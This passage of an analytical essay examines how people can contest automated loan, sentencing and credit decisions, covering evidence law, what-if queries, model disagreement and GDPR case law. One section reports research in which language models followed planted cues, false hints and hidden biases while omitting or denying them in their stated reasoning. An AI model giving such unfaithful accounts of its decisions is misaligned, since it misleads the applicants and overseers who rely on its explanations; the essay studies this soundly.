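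In *Beyond the Witness*, Cheng and Nunn (2019) argue for a larger change. They say evidence law concentrates on witnesses because most evidence once came from individual observation, whereas much of it now comes from standardised processes that leave little to individual judgement. They want courts to examine these processes through fuller disclosure and black-box testing, which means running a process on cases with known answers and counting its mistakes. They would keep cross-examination for evidence that depends on a person.

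Roth's reply, *Beyond Cross-Examination* (2019), welcomes the new tests but rejects the division between people and processes, because most evidence involves both. A DNA laboratory follows standard thresholds, but its analysts sometimes decide to override them. An eyewitness's choice of a suspect from a set of photographs depends on how the police arranged the set. Cheng and Nunn would cross-examine a perfume tester who simply sniffs two fragrances and says whether they differ. Roth asks why a court shouldn't give him known samples and count his errors, which would inform a jury better than general questions about his lack of standards.

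The loan refusal supports Roth's view. An applicant could learn most about the formula by running it, and most about the name-based record matching by questioning whoever set it up.

Roth also lists credit scores among the software results that are hard to check against a known truth. The bank can check whether about 69 per cent of its approved borrowers with a score of 0.69 repay. It can't do this for people it refused, and one borrower's repayment or default can't show that 0.69 was the wrong score for that person.

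### When the method is a trade secret

Anyone who wants to test a model needs its owner's permission or a court order. In *State v. Fair*, a criminal case in Washington State, the defence asked for the source code of TrueAllele, a program that interprets DNA evidence. Prosecutors replied in 2016 that TrueAllele was not a black box because its basic principles had been published. Its makers let defendants run the program for a limited time and under restrictions, but did not let them see the source code.

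Roth objects that a sound method can be badly programmed. The best evidence comes from New Jersey, where an expert examined the code of a breath-testing machine, the Alcotest 7110. He recorded 19,500 errors and believed nine could affect a reading. Blowing into the machine might never have revealed those nine. But he could not say with reasonable certainty that any of them had produced a false result, and the reviewing court did not exclude the readings. The New Jersey Supreme Court later required changes to the program. Reading the code improved the machine for future drivers but didn't give any past driver proof that his reading was wrong.

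The Wisconsin Supreme Court faced a similar conflict over a risk score in *State v. Loomis* (2016). A judge had sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing a report from COMPAS, a commercial program that rated him a high risk for reoffending. The company would not disclose how the program weighed its factors, calling its method a trade secret, so Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score's accuracy. The court ruled against him, reasoning that he could check his own answers to the questionnaire and the public records behind the score, and could give the judge other information. It also said that a score must not decide a sentence, and it required written warnings to judges, including one that the scores rest on data about groups.

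Under the ruling, Loomis could correct the facts about himself and add new ones, but he had no way to find out whether the program had weighed them sensibly. One possible compromise would have been to let him run the program on altered answers, so that he could see what changed his score without seeing the code.

### Evidence of a wrong input

Freiesleben and colleagues leave aside how a challenger gets access and name three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision: a wrong feature value, disagreement among equally good models, and overruling evidence. Each bears on the applicant's own case, unlike the explanations covered by their first three theorems, which bear only on some file near hers.

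Correcting the file for the namesake's missed payment raises the applicant's probability to 0.69, which is enough for approval. By Theorem 5, if the bank's model makes correct decisions and she can prove that her true values lead to a different decision, then the refusal was wrong. This follows because the decision on her corrected file is correct by assumption, and the bank made the opposite decision.

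The theorem assumes that the model is right about everyone, but the proof only needs it to be right about her corrected file. Her argument therefore holds even if the bank admits that its model makes many mistakes, unless the bank has some reason to think that 0.69 is one of them.

She can use a what-if query to find out whether an error is worth pursuing. If the bank had also recorded her year and a half in her job as one year, correcting that alone would raise her probability only to 0.57, and the bank would still refuse her. But queries could not have shown her that the missed payment was someone else's. She has to see the file to find that mistake, and she needs some other record to prove it.

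### Evidence from other models

Suppose instead that the file is correct. The bank trains its model another 100 times on the same data, changing only choices that its developers made by convention or at random. All 100 models are about equally accurate, but 38 approve the applicant and 62 refuse her.

Theorem 4 turns this disagreement into a probability of error. Let q be the probability that a model produced in this way approves her. If approval is the correct decision, such a model is wrong about her with probability 1 − q. If refusal is correct, it is wrong with probability q. Nobody has to know which decision is correct to conclude that

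P(error) ≥ min(q, 1 − q)

q is estimated at about 0.38 from the bank's 100 models, so the estimated chance of error is at least 0.38. With a sample this small, the true value of q could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.29 to 0.48.

The 0.38 is the chance that the bank's way of building models produces one that is wrong about her, not the chance that the bank wrongly refused her. If refusing her was correct, the mistaken models are the 38 that approve her, and the bank happened to use one that was right. The bound is also the same whichever side has the majority. It would still be 0.38 if 62 models had approved her, although she would then have a much better case.

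She needs a further premise to draw a conclusion about her own refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that there is equal reason to trust each model, because the models come from the same process and the bank has no evidence for favouring one. If the models are equally likely to be right about her, there is a 38 per cent chance that she should have got the loan. That looks like the serious possibility of error that Huang and Grote require for a review, but it is weak support for a reversal because the refusal is still more likely to be right than wrong.

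What the bank should do next depends on how widely the probabilities vary. If nearly all 100 models give her a probability between 0.57 and 0.63, she is a borderline case, and a smaller loan might make sense. If the probabilities range from 0.2 to 0.9, the bank knows very little about her and should find out more before deciding.

Agreement among the models would not prove the refusal right. They all learned from the same records, and all 100 might refuse her if those records wrongly list many borrowers as having defaulted. The bound would then be zero, which rules nothing out. The bank could also produce agreement on purpose by retraining only in ways that barely change the model. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want the models drawn at random from the plausible ones, without regard to the applicant's file.

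The theorem assumes that her recorded features are correct, so she should have the file corrected before anyone counts votes. If nearly all 100 models then approve the corrected file, the bank can hardly dismiss her 0.69 as a quirk of one model.

### Evidence the model cannot take in

Suppose that the applicant has signed a contract for a better-paid job that starts in two months. The formula has no feature for a future job, so she can't test its effect with a query. She can only enter the new salary, say 48 thousand, with no years in the job. That gives a z of 0.4 and a probability of 0.599, just short of approval, because the income adds 0.4 and losing her one year in the job subtracts 0.2. But this is the formula's estimate for people who have recently started work at that salary, some of them after losing another job, not for someone who has been offered a rise to move.

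Freiesleben and colleagues defend such evidence with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have. Their Theorem 6 supports the principle by comparing two ideal models, one of which uses additional features. That model should make no more wrong decisions on average than the other, because at worst it could ignore the extra information.

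The theorem is correct if the threshold is one half, but at this bank's threshold of 0.60 the number of mistakes can rise. Take 200 people of whom 62 per cent would repay. The bank approves them all and makes 76 mistakes. Then it learns a fact that divides them into 100 people with a repayment rate of 65 per cent and 100 with a rate of 59 per cent. It now refuses the second group. It makes 35 mistakes among those it approves and 59 among those it refuses, or 94 in total.

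The bank is still better off. A threshold of 0.60 makes sense if a default costs the bank one and a half times what it earns from a repaid loan. If the earnings from one repaid loan count as 1, the cost of the bank's mistakes falls from 114 to 111.5. So the extra evidence serves the bank's aims, as Freiesleben and colleagues intended, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the number of people who are mistakenly refused.

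The theorem also compares rules that the bank applies to everybody, whereas in an appeal people volunteer the facts that help them. An applicant who missed her payments because of illness will say so, but may not mention that she is on a temporary contract. A bank that accepts volunteered evidence at face value will approve some people it should have refused, so its staff would also need to cross-examine applicants to some extent.

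All three kinds of evidence place demands on the bank, which has to train extra models that meet its standards, open its files, risk exposing its methods and have someone read what applicants send in. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that a right to contest means little without such evidence, and that a decision maker who can't provide it should perhaps not automate the decision. This is more persuasive for a mortgage than for a small overdraft, where a full review could cost more than the sum at stake.

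### Letting the applicant choose the questions

Huang and Grote start with the ways a decision can go wrong, because different failures require different questions. They discuss wrong data, discrimination and failure to generalise.

Their example of discrimination is Kyle Behm, whose rejection for low-skilled service jobs led to a lawsuit. The hiring software used a personality test, and he had bipolar disorder. His case depends on a what-if question, whether a better test result would have got him an interview. If not, he can't blame the test for his rejection. If so, he still has to show that his illness lowered his result but had little bearing on the work. He had reports from earlier jobs to help him show this, which another applicant with the same result might not have.

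For this purpose it doesn't matter whether the test was the main reason. Huang and Grote imagine Kenji, who would have got a job with one more year of experience, and also if he had been white. An explanation program would probably report the year of experience as the smaller change. They argue that he can still contest the decision because race should have made no difference. This avoids the dispute over how to rank features, but race can be queried only if it is one of the inputs. If a model uses postcodes that closely follow race, changing a single field won't reveal the problem.

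A model fails to generalise when it has learned a pattern that usually holds but doesn't fit the person it is assessing. Huang and Grote describe Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model rates as likely to develop chronic fatigue. The pattern is reasonable, since vegan diets tend to be low in iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood condition that tends to cause excess iron. If he learns that his diet produced the rating, he can explain why he is probably among the few people the model gets wrong, though he would need to know a fair amount of medicine to see this.

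No single explanation from the bank or hospital would serve all these people, so Huang and Grote propose letting the person the decision is about query the model a limited number of times. She knows things about herself that the decision maker does not, and she can test her own suspicions instead of receiving whichever explanation suits the institution.

The reasons for a limit on testing conflict with the applicant's need to check combinations of features. Suppose another bank's formula added 0.15 to z for men and 0.15 for white applicants. The applicant, a woman who isn't white, has a z of 0.2 and needs 0.405. Changing either feature alone gives 0.35 and another refusal, but changing both gives 0.5 and an approval. If she tested each feature separately and saw only the decisions, she would wrongly conclude that neither sex nor race had affected the outcome. With two suspect features there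 are three changes to test, and with ten there are 1,023.

She would need fewer queries if the bank gave her the probability each time, because either change alone would raise it from 0.55 to 0.59. But giving out exact probabilities makes the model easy to copy. Anyone who knows the form of the original bank's formula could work out the rest from five of them, her own and one for each of the four features with only that feature changed. More complex models take more queries, but Huang and Grote accept that unlimited access could let people reconstruct a model or infer private information about others. Techniques that protect privacy work only if the number of queries is limited.

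Applicants could also use what they learn to game the model. Someone who finds out that a debt ratio of 39 per cent is enough might move a debt into a relative's name for a month. Huang and Grote worry that privileged people are better placed to do this, and that openness could therefore widen inequality in the long run. The danger is greatest for features that people can change on paper without becoming more likely to repay.

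She has only a few queries, so she has to choose them well. She could test her most likely suspicions first, or spread her queries over different kinds of feature. Huang and Grote would prefer a case worker who knows the model and earlier disputes, and who would act like a doctor asking about habits a patient never thought to mention. That would help, but it would remove much of the appeal of what-if explanations, which is that they are cheap and need no expert. Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is tolerable.

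### What a person can answer and a model cannot

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) argues that discrimination could be easier to detect in a model's decisions than in human ones, because a model can be rerun. An investigator can change the model's input and see whether the decision changes, but can't find out what a loan officer would have decided if the same applicant had been of another race. The officer may not know, and has an incentive to say that it would have made no difference.

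Kleinberg and colleagues don't expect this benefit to come automatically. Institutions would have to keep the model's training data, record which outcome they chose for it to predict and which features they considered, and let outsiders examine and run it. They expect to find most discrimination in the choices of data, outcome and features, and an investigator can't learn why somebody made those choices by querying the finished model. Without such records, the investigator would have to rely on what the bank's staff remember, with all the problems of questioning people.

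The applicant's questions therefore divide between the two kinds of decision maker. In this comparison, the officer is one who decided her case himself.

| Question | Loan officer | Loan formula |
|---|---|---|
| What information did you have about me? | He can show her the file, if he kept it | The bank can show her the four values |
| What if I had missed only one payment? | He can only guess what he would have done | Approved, at 0.69 |
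| Would another decision maker have approved me? | Colleagues could judge the file afresh | 38 of 100 retrained models would |
| What do you mean by a poor record? | He can explain his words | Only the bank's staff can explain the letter |
| Does my new contract help? | He can weigh it on the spot | No feature for it |
| Why is the threshold 0.60? | He can answer if he helped to set it | Only the bank's staff can answer |
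| Would I have repaid? | Unknown | Unknown |

The formula's advantage is clearest on the second question. An officer's answer would be a guess about himself, and the choice-blindness experiments show how confidently people can be wrong about their own choices. The officer has the advantage when she brings up something new or doesn't understand him. For the third question, asking several officers to judge the same file would also test human decisions well, but it takes their time, while a bank can retrain a small model 100 times at little expense.

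Neither kind of questioning can settle whether she would have repaid. To learn more, the bank would have to lend to some of the people its formula refuses. It would then find out whether 55 in a hundred repay, but it would learn about her only if she were one of the borrowers.

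## What happens when a language model is asked to defend its decision?

Suppose the invented bank uses a language model instead of its formula to assess the applicant. The model refuses her and writes that her debt ratio of 45 per cent is too high. She asks whether it would have approved her with one missed payment instead of two. It replies that it would not, because her debt alone decided the matter. A loan officer could have this conversation but the formula could not, so the model seems able to answer for its decision as a witness would.

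A language model writes text in small pieces, calculating each one from all the text before it. When the applicant asks her question, the model processes the file, its own refusal and the question, and calculates a reply as a second output. It can draw on its internal processing of the earlier text, so the reply may be accurate. But ordinary training mostly rewards replies that resemble human writing or that people rate as helpful, and doesn't check whether they match what produced the decision. To find out whether the reply is true, the bank would have to run the model on a file with one missed payment.

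Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can affect the verdict because the model processes it before deciding, whereas a justification written afterwards cannot. But the model also processes the rest of the file, and something there can sway the verdict without appearing in the reasoning.

### Planting a cue

Researchers test for such omissions by asking a question with and without a cue that ought not to affect the answer, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the model switches to B when the cue is present, they check whether its explanation mentions the cue. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023), which found that models followed such cues without mentioning them. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues,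 2025) tested six kinds of cue on two reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. When a cue had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Chains of thought that omitted the cue tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Each cue pointed to a wrong answer. The table covers the five cues that consisted of added text. Its middle column is calculated from Young's counts.

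| What the cue claimed | Answers it changed | Changed answers where the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer before | About 11 per cent | 35.5 per cent |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | About 34 per cent | 53.9 per cent |
| A label on the question gives this answer | About 26 per cent | 69.9 per cent |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | About 47 per cent | 77.7 per cent |
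| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | About 54 per cent | 79.4 per cent |

Individual models acknowledged the cues in 39.7 to 89.9 per cent of cases, and larger models did not consistently do so more often. These rates are higher than the earlier ones, but they don't show that models have become more candid. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75 per cent here, against 39 in the earlier study, and Young suggests that blunter cues, a looser standard for acknowledgement or an update to the model could explain the difference. The rates also depend heavily on the scoring method. Qwen3.5-27B's rate was 68 per cent according to one automated judge and 99 per cent according to another procedure applied to the same answers.

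These figures describe the chains of thought, which a loan applicant might never see. Young also searched for words connected with the cue, and found them in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young infers that models recognise the influence and suppress it. The word search can't establish that, because it also counts passages that mention the professor only to dismiss him, and because a short answer leaves out most of the chain of thought. Still, someone who received only the final answer would usually not have learned about the cue.

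Asking the model directly may not help either. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which reasoning models denied seeing any hint in a question while using the hint to answer it.

### Loans and job applications

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for ordinary details that change a decision without appearing in the reasons, instead of remarks a bank is unlikely to write in a file, such as "a Stanford professor would refuse her". They had seven language models decide on loans, job interviews and university places. A separate model read a few of the applications and suggested details that might matter. For each detail, the researchers made two versions of each application, with and without it. They called a detail an unverbalised bias if it shifted decisions in one direction more than chance would explain and the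 model cited it in no more than 30 per cent of the responses where the decision had changed.

Claude Sonnet 4 refused one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It treated the debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable in the refusal, but wrote in the approval that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. It did not mention religion in either response. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision changed.

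The bank's model gave the applicant much the same reason, and a comparator like this could show whether something else had tipped its decision.

In the hiring test, Claude Sonnet 4 favoured women by about 3 to 5 points, depending on how the researchers signalled gender. Five of the seven models favoured Black candidates by a similar margin, and QwQ-32B favoured Spanish speakers by 4 points, again mostly without citing these details. The effects are small, and the models often mentioned what influenced them. Across the three tasks, when a combination of model and detail did not count as a hidden bias, the reason in 83 per cent of cases was that the model had cited the detail often enough. But the standard for citing was generous, since a model that wrote that gender was "not a factor" still counted as having cited it.

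An applicant can also learn little about her own refusal from an average of 3.7 points, because a language model can give different verdicts on the same file. Lenders can reduce this variation by always taking the most probable output, but many systems choose partly at random. Suppose the bank's model would approve the applicant's unchanged file in 12 of 30 runs, and the same file with only one missed payment in 21 of 30. Her missed payments clearly matter. Yet if the model reconsidered her unchanged file once, she would have a 40 per cent chance of approval, and she might credit whatever she had said since the refusal. To find out what a change would do, she would need many runs of each version of her file, whereas a single what-if query is enough with the loan formula.

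### Does leaving out a cue make an explanation false?

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which omit something that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite something that did not. The planted-cue test detects only incompleteness. If a person's debt and religion both affected the model's verdict, an explanation that cited only the debt would be sound but incomplete.

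*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) goes further and argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This seems right in some cases. Suppose a colleague tells a loan officer to look again at an applicant's file, and the officer then notices a debt he had missed and refuses the loan because of it. "Her debt is too high" is a fair account of his decision, even though it leaves out the colleague's remark. A cue may sometimes affect a model in the same way. This defence is weaker for the two loan applications, because the model was given the same debt ratio both times and weighed it in opposite ways.

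Erasure can test whether an explanation is unsound by removing what it cites. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) put 100 questions from medical licensing exams to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded. The models had to quote the passage behind each step of their reasoning. The researchers then blanked out one quoted passage at a time and asked again, and only about one removal in ten changed the answer.

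Afolabi and colleagues take this as a sign, but not as proof, that many of the stated steps were rationalisations. It could also mean that the questions contained more evidence than the models needed, as when an applicant breaks two of a bank's rules and either would be enough for a refusal. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) raises the same difficulty. It tested models on 150 medical exam questions and found that correct answers often had less causally faithful explanations than wrong ones. Some of the correct answers may also have had more support than they needed, but either way, a correct answer is poor evidence that the model's stated reason was the real one.

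Models also give unfaithful reasoning when nobody has planted or removed anything. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) studied ordinary test questions. It describes one sign of unfaithfulness, in which a model gives the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and changes its argument to suit each. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely.

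### Can an explanation predict the next decision?

An explanation that leaves something out may still be useful. If the model tells the applicant that it refuses people with debt ratios above 40 per cent, and it then does so, she has learned something true about it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measured this kind of usefulness for 18 language models. Each model made a prediction about a person, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon resign, and explained it. Five other models then tried to predict its answer for a similar person who differed in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

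gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors were right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 78 per cent with it, the gain would be 8 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 27 per cent. The actual gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent, so every model's explanations helped on average. Even perfect explanations could not have produced a gain of 100 per cent, because the models were not fully consistent. For Qwen3-32B, the highest possible gain was about 78 per cent and the measured gain was 36 per cent.

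Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next answer wrong. In one case GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. Nobody reading the first explanation would have had reason to doubt it. The gain was lowest on moral dilemmas like this, at 6 per cent, and highest on diagnosing diabetes, at 43 per cent. When the models predicted people's incomes, changes in education and occupation were more likely to produce misleading explanations than changes in race or sex, which suggests that the models mainly had trouble describing how they used complicated information.

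These predictors were language models, and people seem to learn much less from the explanations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no general-knowledge questions and asked them to predict its answer to a related question. When the volunteers also saw GPT-4's explanation, their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, and their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

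Hong and Roth count this as a modest benefit. On 700 questions, though, two percentage points is 14 more correct predictions, and the volunteers had become far more confident. Some of that confidence may have come from considering the question a second time. But Hong and Roth also found that some people changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because the explanation contained a convincing detail that had no bearing on GPT-4's next answer. Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also determined the answer to the follow-up question. For example, "we refuse anyone with a debt ratio above 40 per cent" would help an applicant more than a thoughtful paragraph on the burdens of debt.

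A language model used in place of the volunteers matched their predictions only about 60 per cent of the time. Results from such models may therefore overstate how much an explanation helps a person reading a refusal letter.

Afolabi and colleagues found a similar gap between how good answers seem and how good they are. Five doctors and ten laypeople rated the three models' replies to 30 questions that patients had posted online. The doctors found clear differences between the models in accuracy, completeness and potential for harm, but the laypeople rated all three about equally well. Laypeople also found the GPT-5 replies that doctors rated more accurate and complete harder to understand. The groups are too small to generalise from, but a bank that tested its refusal letters on customers could easily choose a clearer letter over a more accurate one.

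### Does a model have special knowledge of its own reasons?

The applicant has more reason to question the model itself if its explanations contain information about its decisions that another model couldn't provide. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested this by replacing a model's explanation with one that a model from another family had written for the same answer. The gain from the model's own explanations was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher, even when the replacements came from stronger models. A model's explanations may therefore contain some information specific to that model, but most of the benefit came from explanations that any capable model could have written. A bank could get nearly as good an account of the refusal from an unrelated model.

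Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no such advantage. They trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would alter their own behaviour, and trained each on the same kind of data about the other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as its own. The two studies are compatible, because Karvonen and colleagues used smaller models and gave them special training, which might have hidden a slight advantage. Training made the models much better at predicting their own responses, but was less successful at getting them to explain themselves. Their explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the confident, specific claims in them about what would change the model's behaviour were often wrong.

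Other researchers have tested introspection by changing a model's internal activity. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), they found the pattern of activity that corresponds to a concept, such as text in capital letters, added it while the model was running, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes noticed and named the concept, and some other models did so less often. Opus 4.1 noticed before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept, so it was not just reading its own output. But it also described one injected thought as overly intense, and the paper warns that such details may be embellishment prompted by the question, so a single sentence can mix a true report with an invented one. In a follow-up, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers injected a concept in only half the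 trials, and told the model this, so that they could count false reports as well as correct ones.

A model may correctly report a concept it was processing but be wrong about whether that concept caused its decision. The bank's model, for example, might correctly report that it was processing her missed payments but be wrong that they led to the refusal. Karvonen and colleagues found this problem in three tools that researchers use to read a model's internal activity. The tools' output usually covered both the relevant detail in the prompt and the behaviour it produced, but one tool's output stated the link between them in only 0.6 per cent of the cases where the link was real. None of the three helped an observer predict what a change to the prompt would do.

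### What happens under pressure?

The applicant may challenge the model if she distrusts its answer, and an experiment by Afolabi and colleagues gives some idea of how easily that answer can change. They added a line to each medical question claiming that a particular option was correct. When the line was true, the models chose the right option 99 to 100 per cent of the time. When it was false, they still followed it 74 to 85 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude mentioned the false hint in about half of these cases, and the other two models almost never did, but Claude followed false hints about as often as the others.

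The models were slightly more willing to accept a true hint than a false one. But they had answered 86 to 92 per cent of the questions correctly without help, so true hints could correct at most 14 answers in a hundred, while false hints could make most of the others wrong. Cross-examination put the nine- and ten-year-olds at the same disadvantage, because they also started with more right answers than wrong ones.

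However, the hint came before the models answered and contained no argument. A model built to follow instructions might reasonably treat "the correct answer is option B" as information from someone who knows. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a model is more likely to change its answer after a good objection than after a bad one. A direct test in the applicant's case would be to tell the bank's model in some conversations that a missed payment belongs to a namesake, make an equally confident but worthless complaint in others, and compare how often it changed its decision. Even if it did so only after the first complaint, it would be relying on her word alone unless somebody checked the record.

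Pressure can also push a model to defend what it has already written. Of the cues in Young's study, models least often acknowledged the false claim that they had previously chosen a particular answer. That claim changed only about one answer in nine, but it resembles the choice-blindness experiments, in which people defended choices they had not made. The applicant's conversation does contain the refusal, so a tendency to stay consistent would lead the model to stand by it, while a tendency to agree with the user would lead it to back down. She can't tell from a single reply which tendency prevailed, if either did. If the model apologises and says she should have had the loan, its apology is no better evidence of a mistake than a witness's retraction.

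### Questioning by a second model

A bank could have a second language model question the first. If the two debated the refusal in front of a judge, the second model might find weaknesses that the applicant would miss. But like a colleague's review of an officer's decision, the debate would mainly test whether debt is a good reason to refuse her, not whether the first model refused her for that reason.

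Karvonen and colleagues had a second model run experiments instead. It reads the first model's responses, picks out something unexpected, changes the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and counts how often the behaviour recurs. For example, in 26 of 30 runs, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of numbers that a short piece of code with inputs named "max" and "min" would produce. When the second model renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the mistake occurred in only 1 of 30 runs, so the names had evidently caused it. In another case, a model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the phrase was changed to "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy. Few people would think to ask about a phrase like that, but the second model could find its effect by changing the wording and rerunning the story.

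An investigation costs about one or two dollars, and cheaper models can do it for less than a tenth of that, so it seems much more practical for a small loan than a review by human experts. The applicant would learn how often the bank's model approved her file as it stood, and how often it approved versions of it with one missed payment, a lower debt ratio or no mention of where she lived.

The second model also writes a summary explaining the behaviour, but Karvonen and colleagues expect many of these summaries to be partly incorrect and rely only on the measured results of the experiments. They also discard cases where an edit changed several things at once or where trivial rewording altered the outcome for no evident reason. A bank could not discard an applicant's case on those grounds. If its model refused her a loan partly because her covering letter was informal, rewriting the letter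 might also make her sound older, richer or better educated, and the experiment would not show which change had got her the loan.

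## What does the law require today?

The applicant can run a what-if query on the bank's model, or have a second model investigate it, only if the bank agrees or a law compels it to allow this. Lawmakers have mostly focused on reasons and human reviewers instead. European law gives her both when the refusal is fully automated, while American federal law gives her specific reasons for a refusal but no right to a review.

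### The European right to contest a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Such a decision is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If a bank relies on the contract or on consent, Article 22(3) entitles the applicant to have a human intervene, to express her point of view and to contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards.

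The applicant needs no evidence of a mistake to use these rights, so the triggering standard is as low as it could be. But Article 22 sets no overturn standard. It does not specify what she would have to prove, and it does not expressly oblige the bank to reverse a refusal that she has shown to be wrong.

The bank could avoid Article 22 by having an employee make the decision, but the employee's role must be more than token. The National Law Review warns that routinely approving a system's recommendation is unlikely to count, and that a reviewer needs enough information and authority to depart from it. Guidance that the Dutch data protection authority issued in July 2025 adds that reviewers must consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*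 (2025). A reviewer who followed this guidance would have to consider overruling evidence such as the applicant's new job contract.

The institution that calculates a credit score is often not the one that refuses the loan. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), a lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from the credit bureau SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but called the individual factors and their weights a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

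The German court that heard her case saw that this argument would leave her unable to get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would owe her none because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated. The CJEU avoided this outcome by ruling that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer's application. A lender that gives a bureau's score only modest weight, and has an employee decide, could still fall outside the ruling.

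### What an explanation must let a person do

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. In the leading case on what this means, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The agency had told CK only that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". When the Austrian data protection authority ordered it to explain further, the agency objected that this would reveal a trade secret.

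An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this was not enough. The ruling became final, but the City of Vienna refused to enforce it. The City said the agency had already done its duty, even though the agency had told CK nothing more since the ruling. When she challenged that refusal, the next court found clear signs that the agency's information was untrue. The information suggested that CK had very good credit standing, but the profile used to turn her down rated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

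The Luxembourg judges held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. This right is mainly meant to let them express their view and contest the decision, which they cannot do effectively until they understand the reasons for it. In effect, the law requires a faithful explanation, so an account of how a sensible credit agency might have scored CK would not be enough, even if she found it convincing.

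A separate question is whether CK must be able to check that an explanation is faithful. The Austrian court feared that a right to information would be useless if companies could supply false information undetected. Its expert wanted the agency to disclose her data, the formula, the value it gave each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He also wanted a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. CK could have used the people on that list as comparators, to check whether the rule that supposedly produced her score also fitted theirs.

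The CJEU did not adopt this list. It said that an agency cannot meet its duty merely by providing a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible. That is sensible if the formula has hundreds of terms and the alternative is a clear explanation. But someone who wants to test an explanation may need the material that is hard to read, and an applicant would learn more from a short formula like the invented bank's than from any summary of it. The judgment does not stop a bank from providing both the formula and an explanation.

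The judges also suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The applicant's bank could comply by telling her that it would have approved her if she had missed only one payment, or by describing any other change that would have got her the loan. With such a counterfactual, the bank chooses which change to describe, whereas a what-if query lets the applicant choose.

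She is better placed to correct the bank's information. The GDPR separately entitles her to see the data the bank holds about her and to have errors corrected, so she could find out that her namesake's missed payment was recorded as hers. Correcting the record would not itself reverse the refusal, so she would still have to contest it or apply again.

### Who may look at a trade secret?

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU ruled out this kind of blanket exclusion. A company that wants to keep information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies if checking an explanation would expose other people's data.

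CK might therefore never see the comparators her court's expert wanted, but the court could use them to check the agency's account. This goes further than the Wisconsin court did in Loomis's case, where the maker of the risk score kept its method secret. The check also depends on an official having the time and skill to carry it out. The Luxembourg court gave its answer more than five years after CK had won a final judgment, and her case then had to go back to Vienna.

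### Models that nobody can explain

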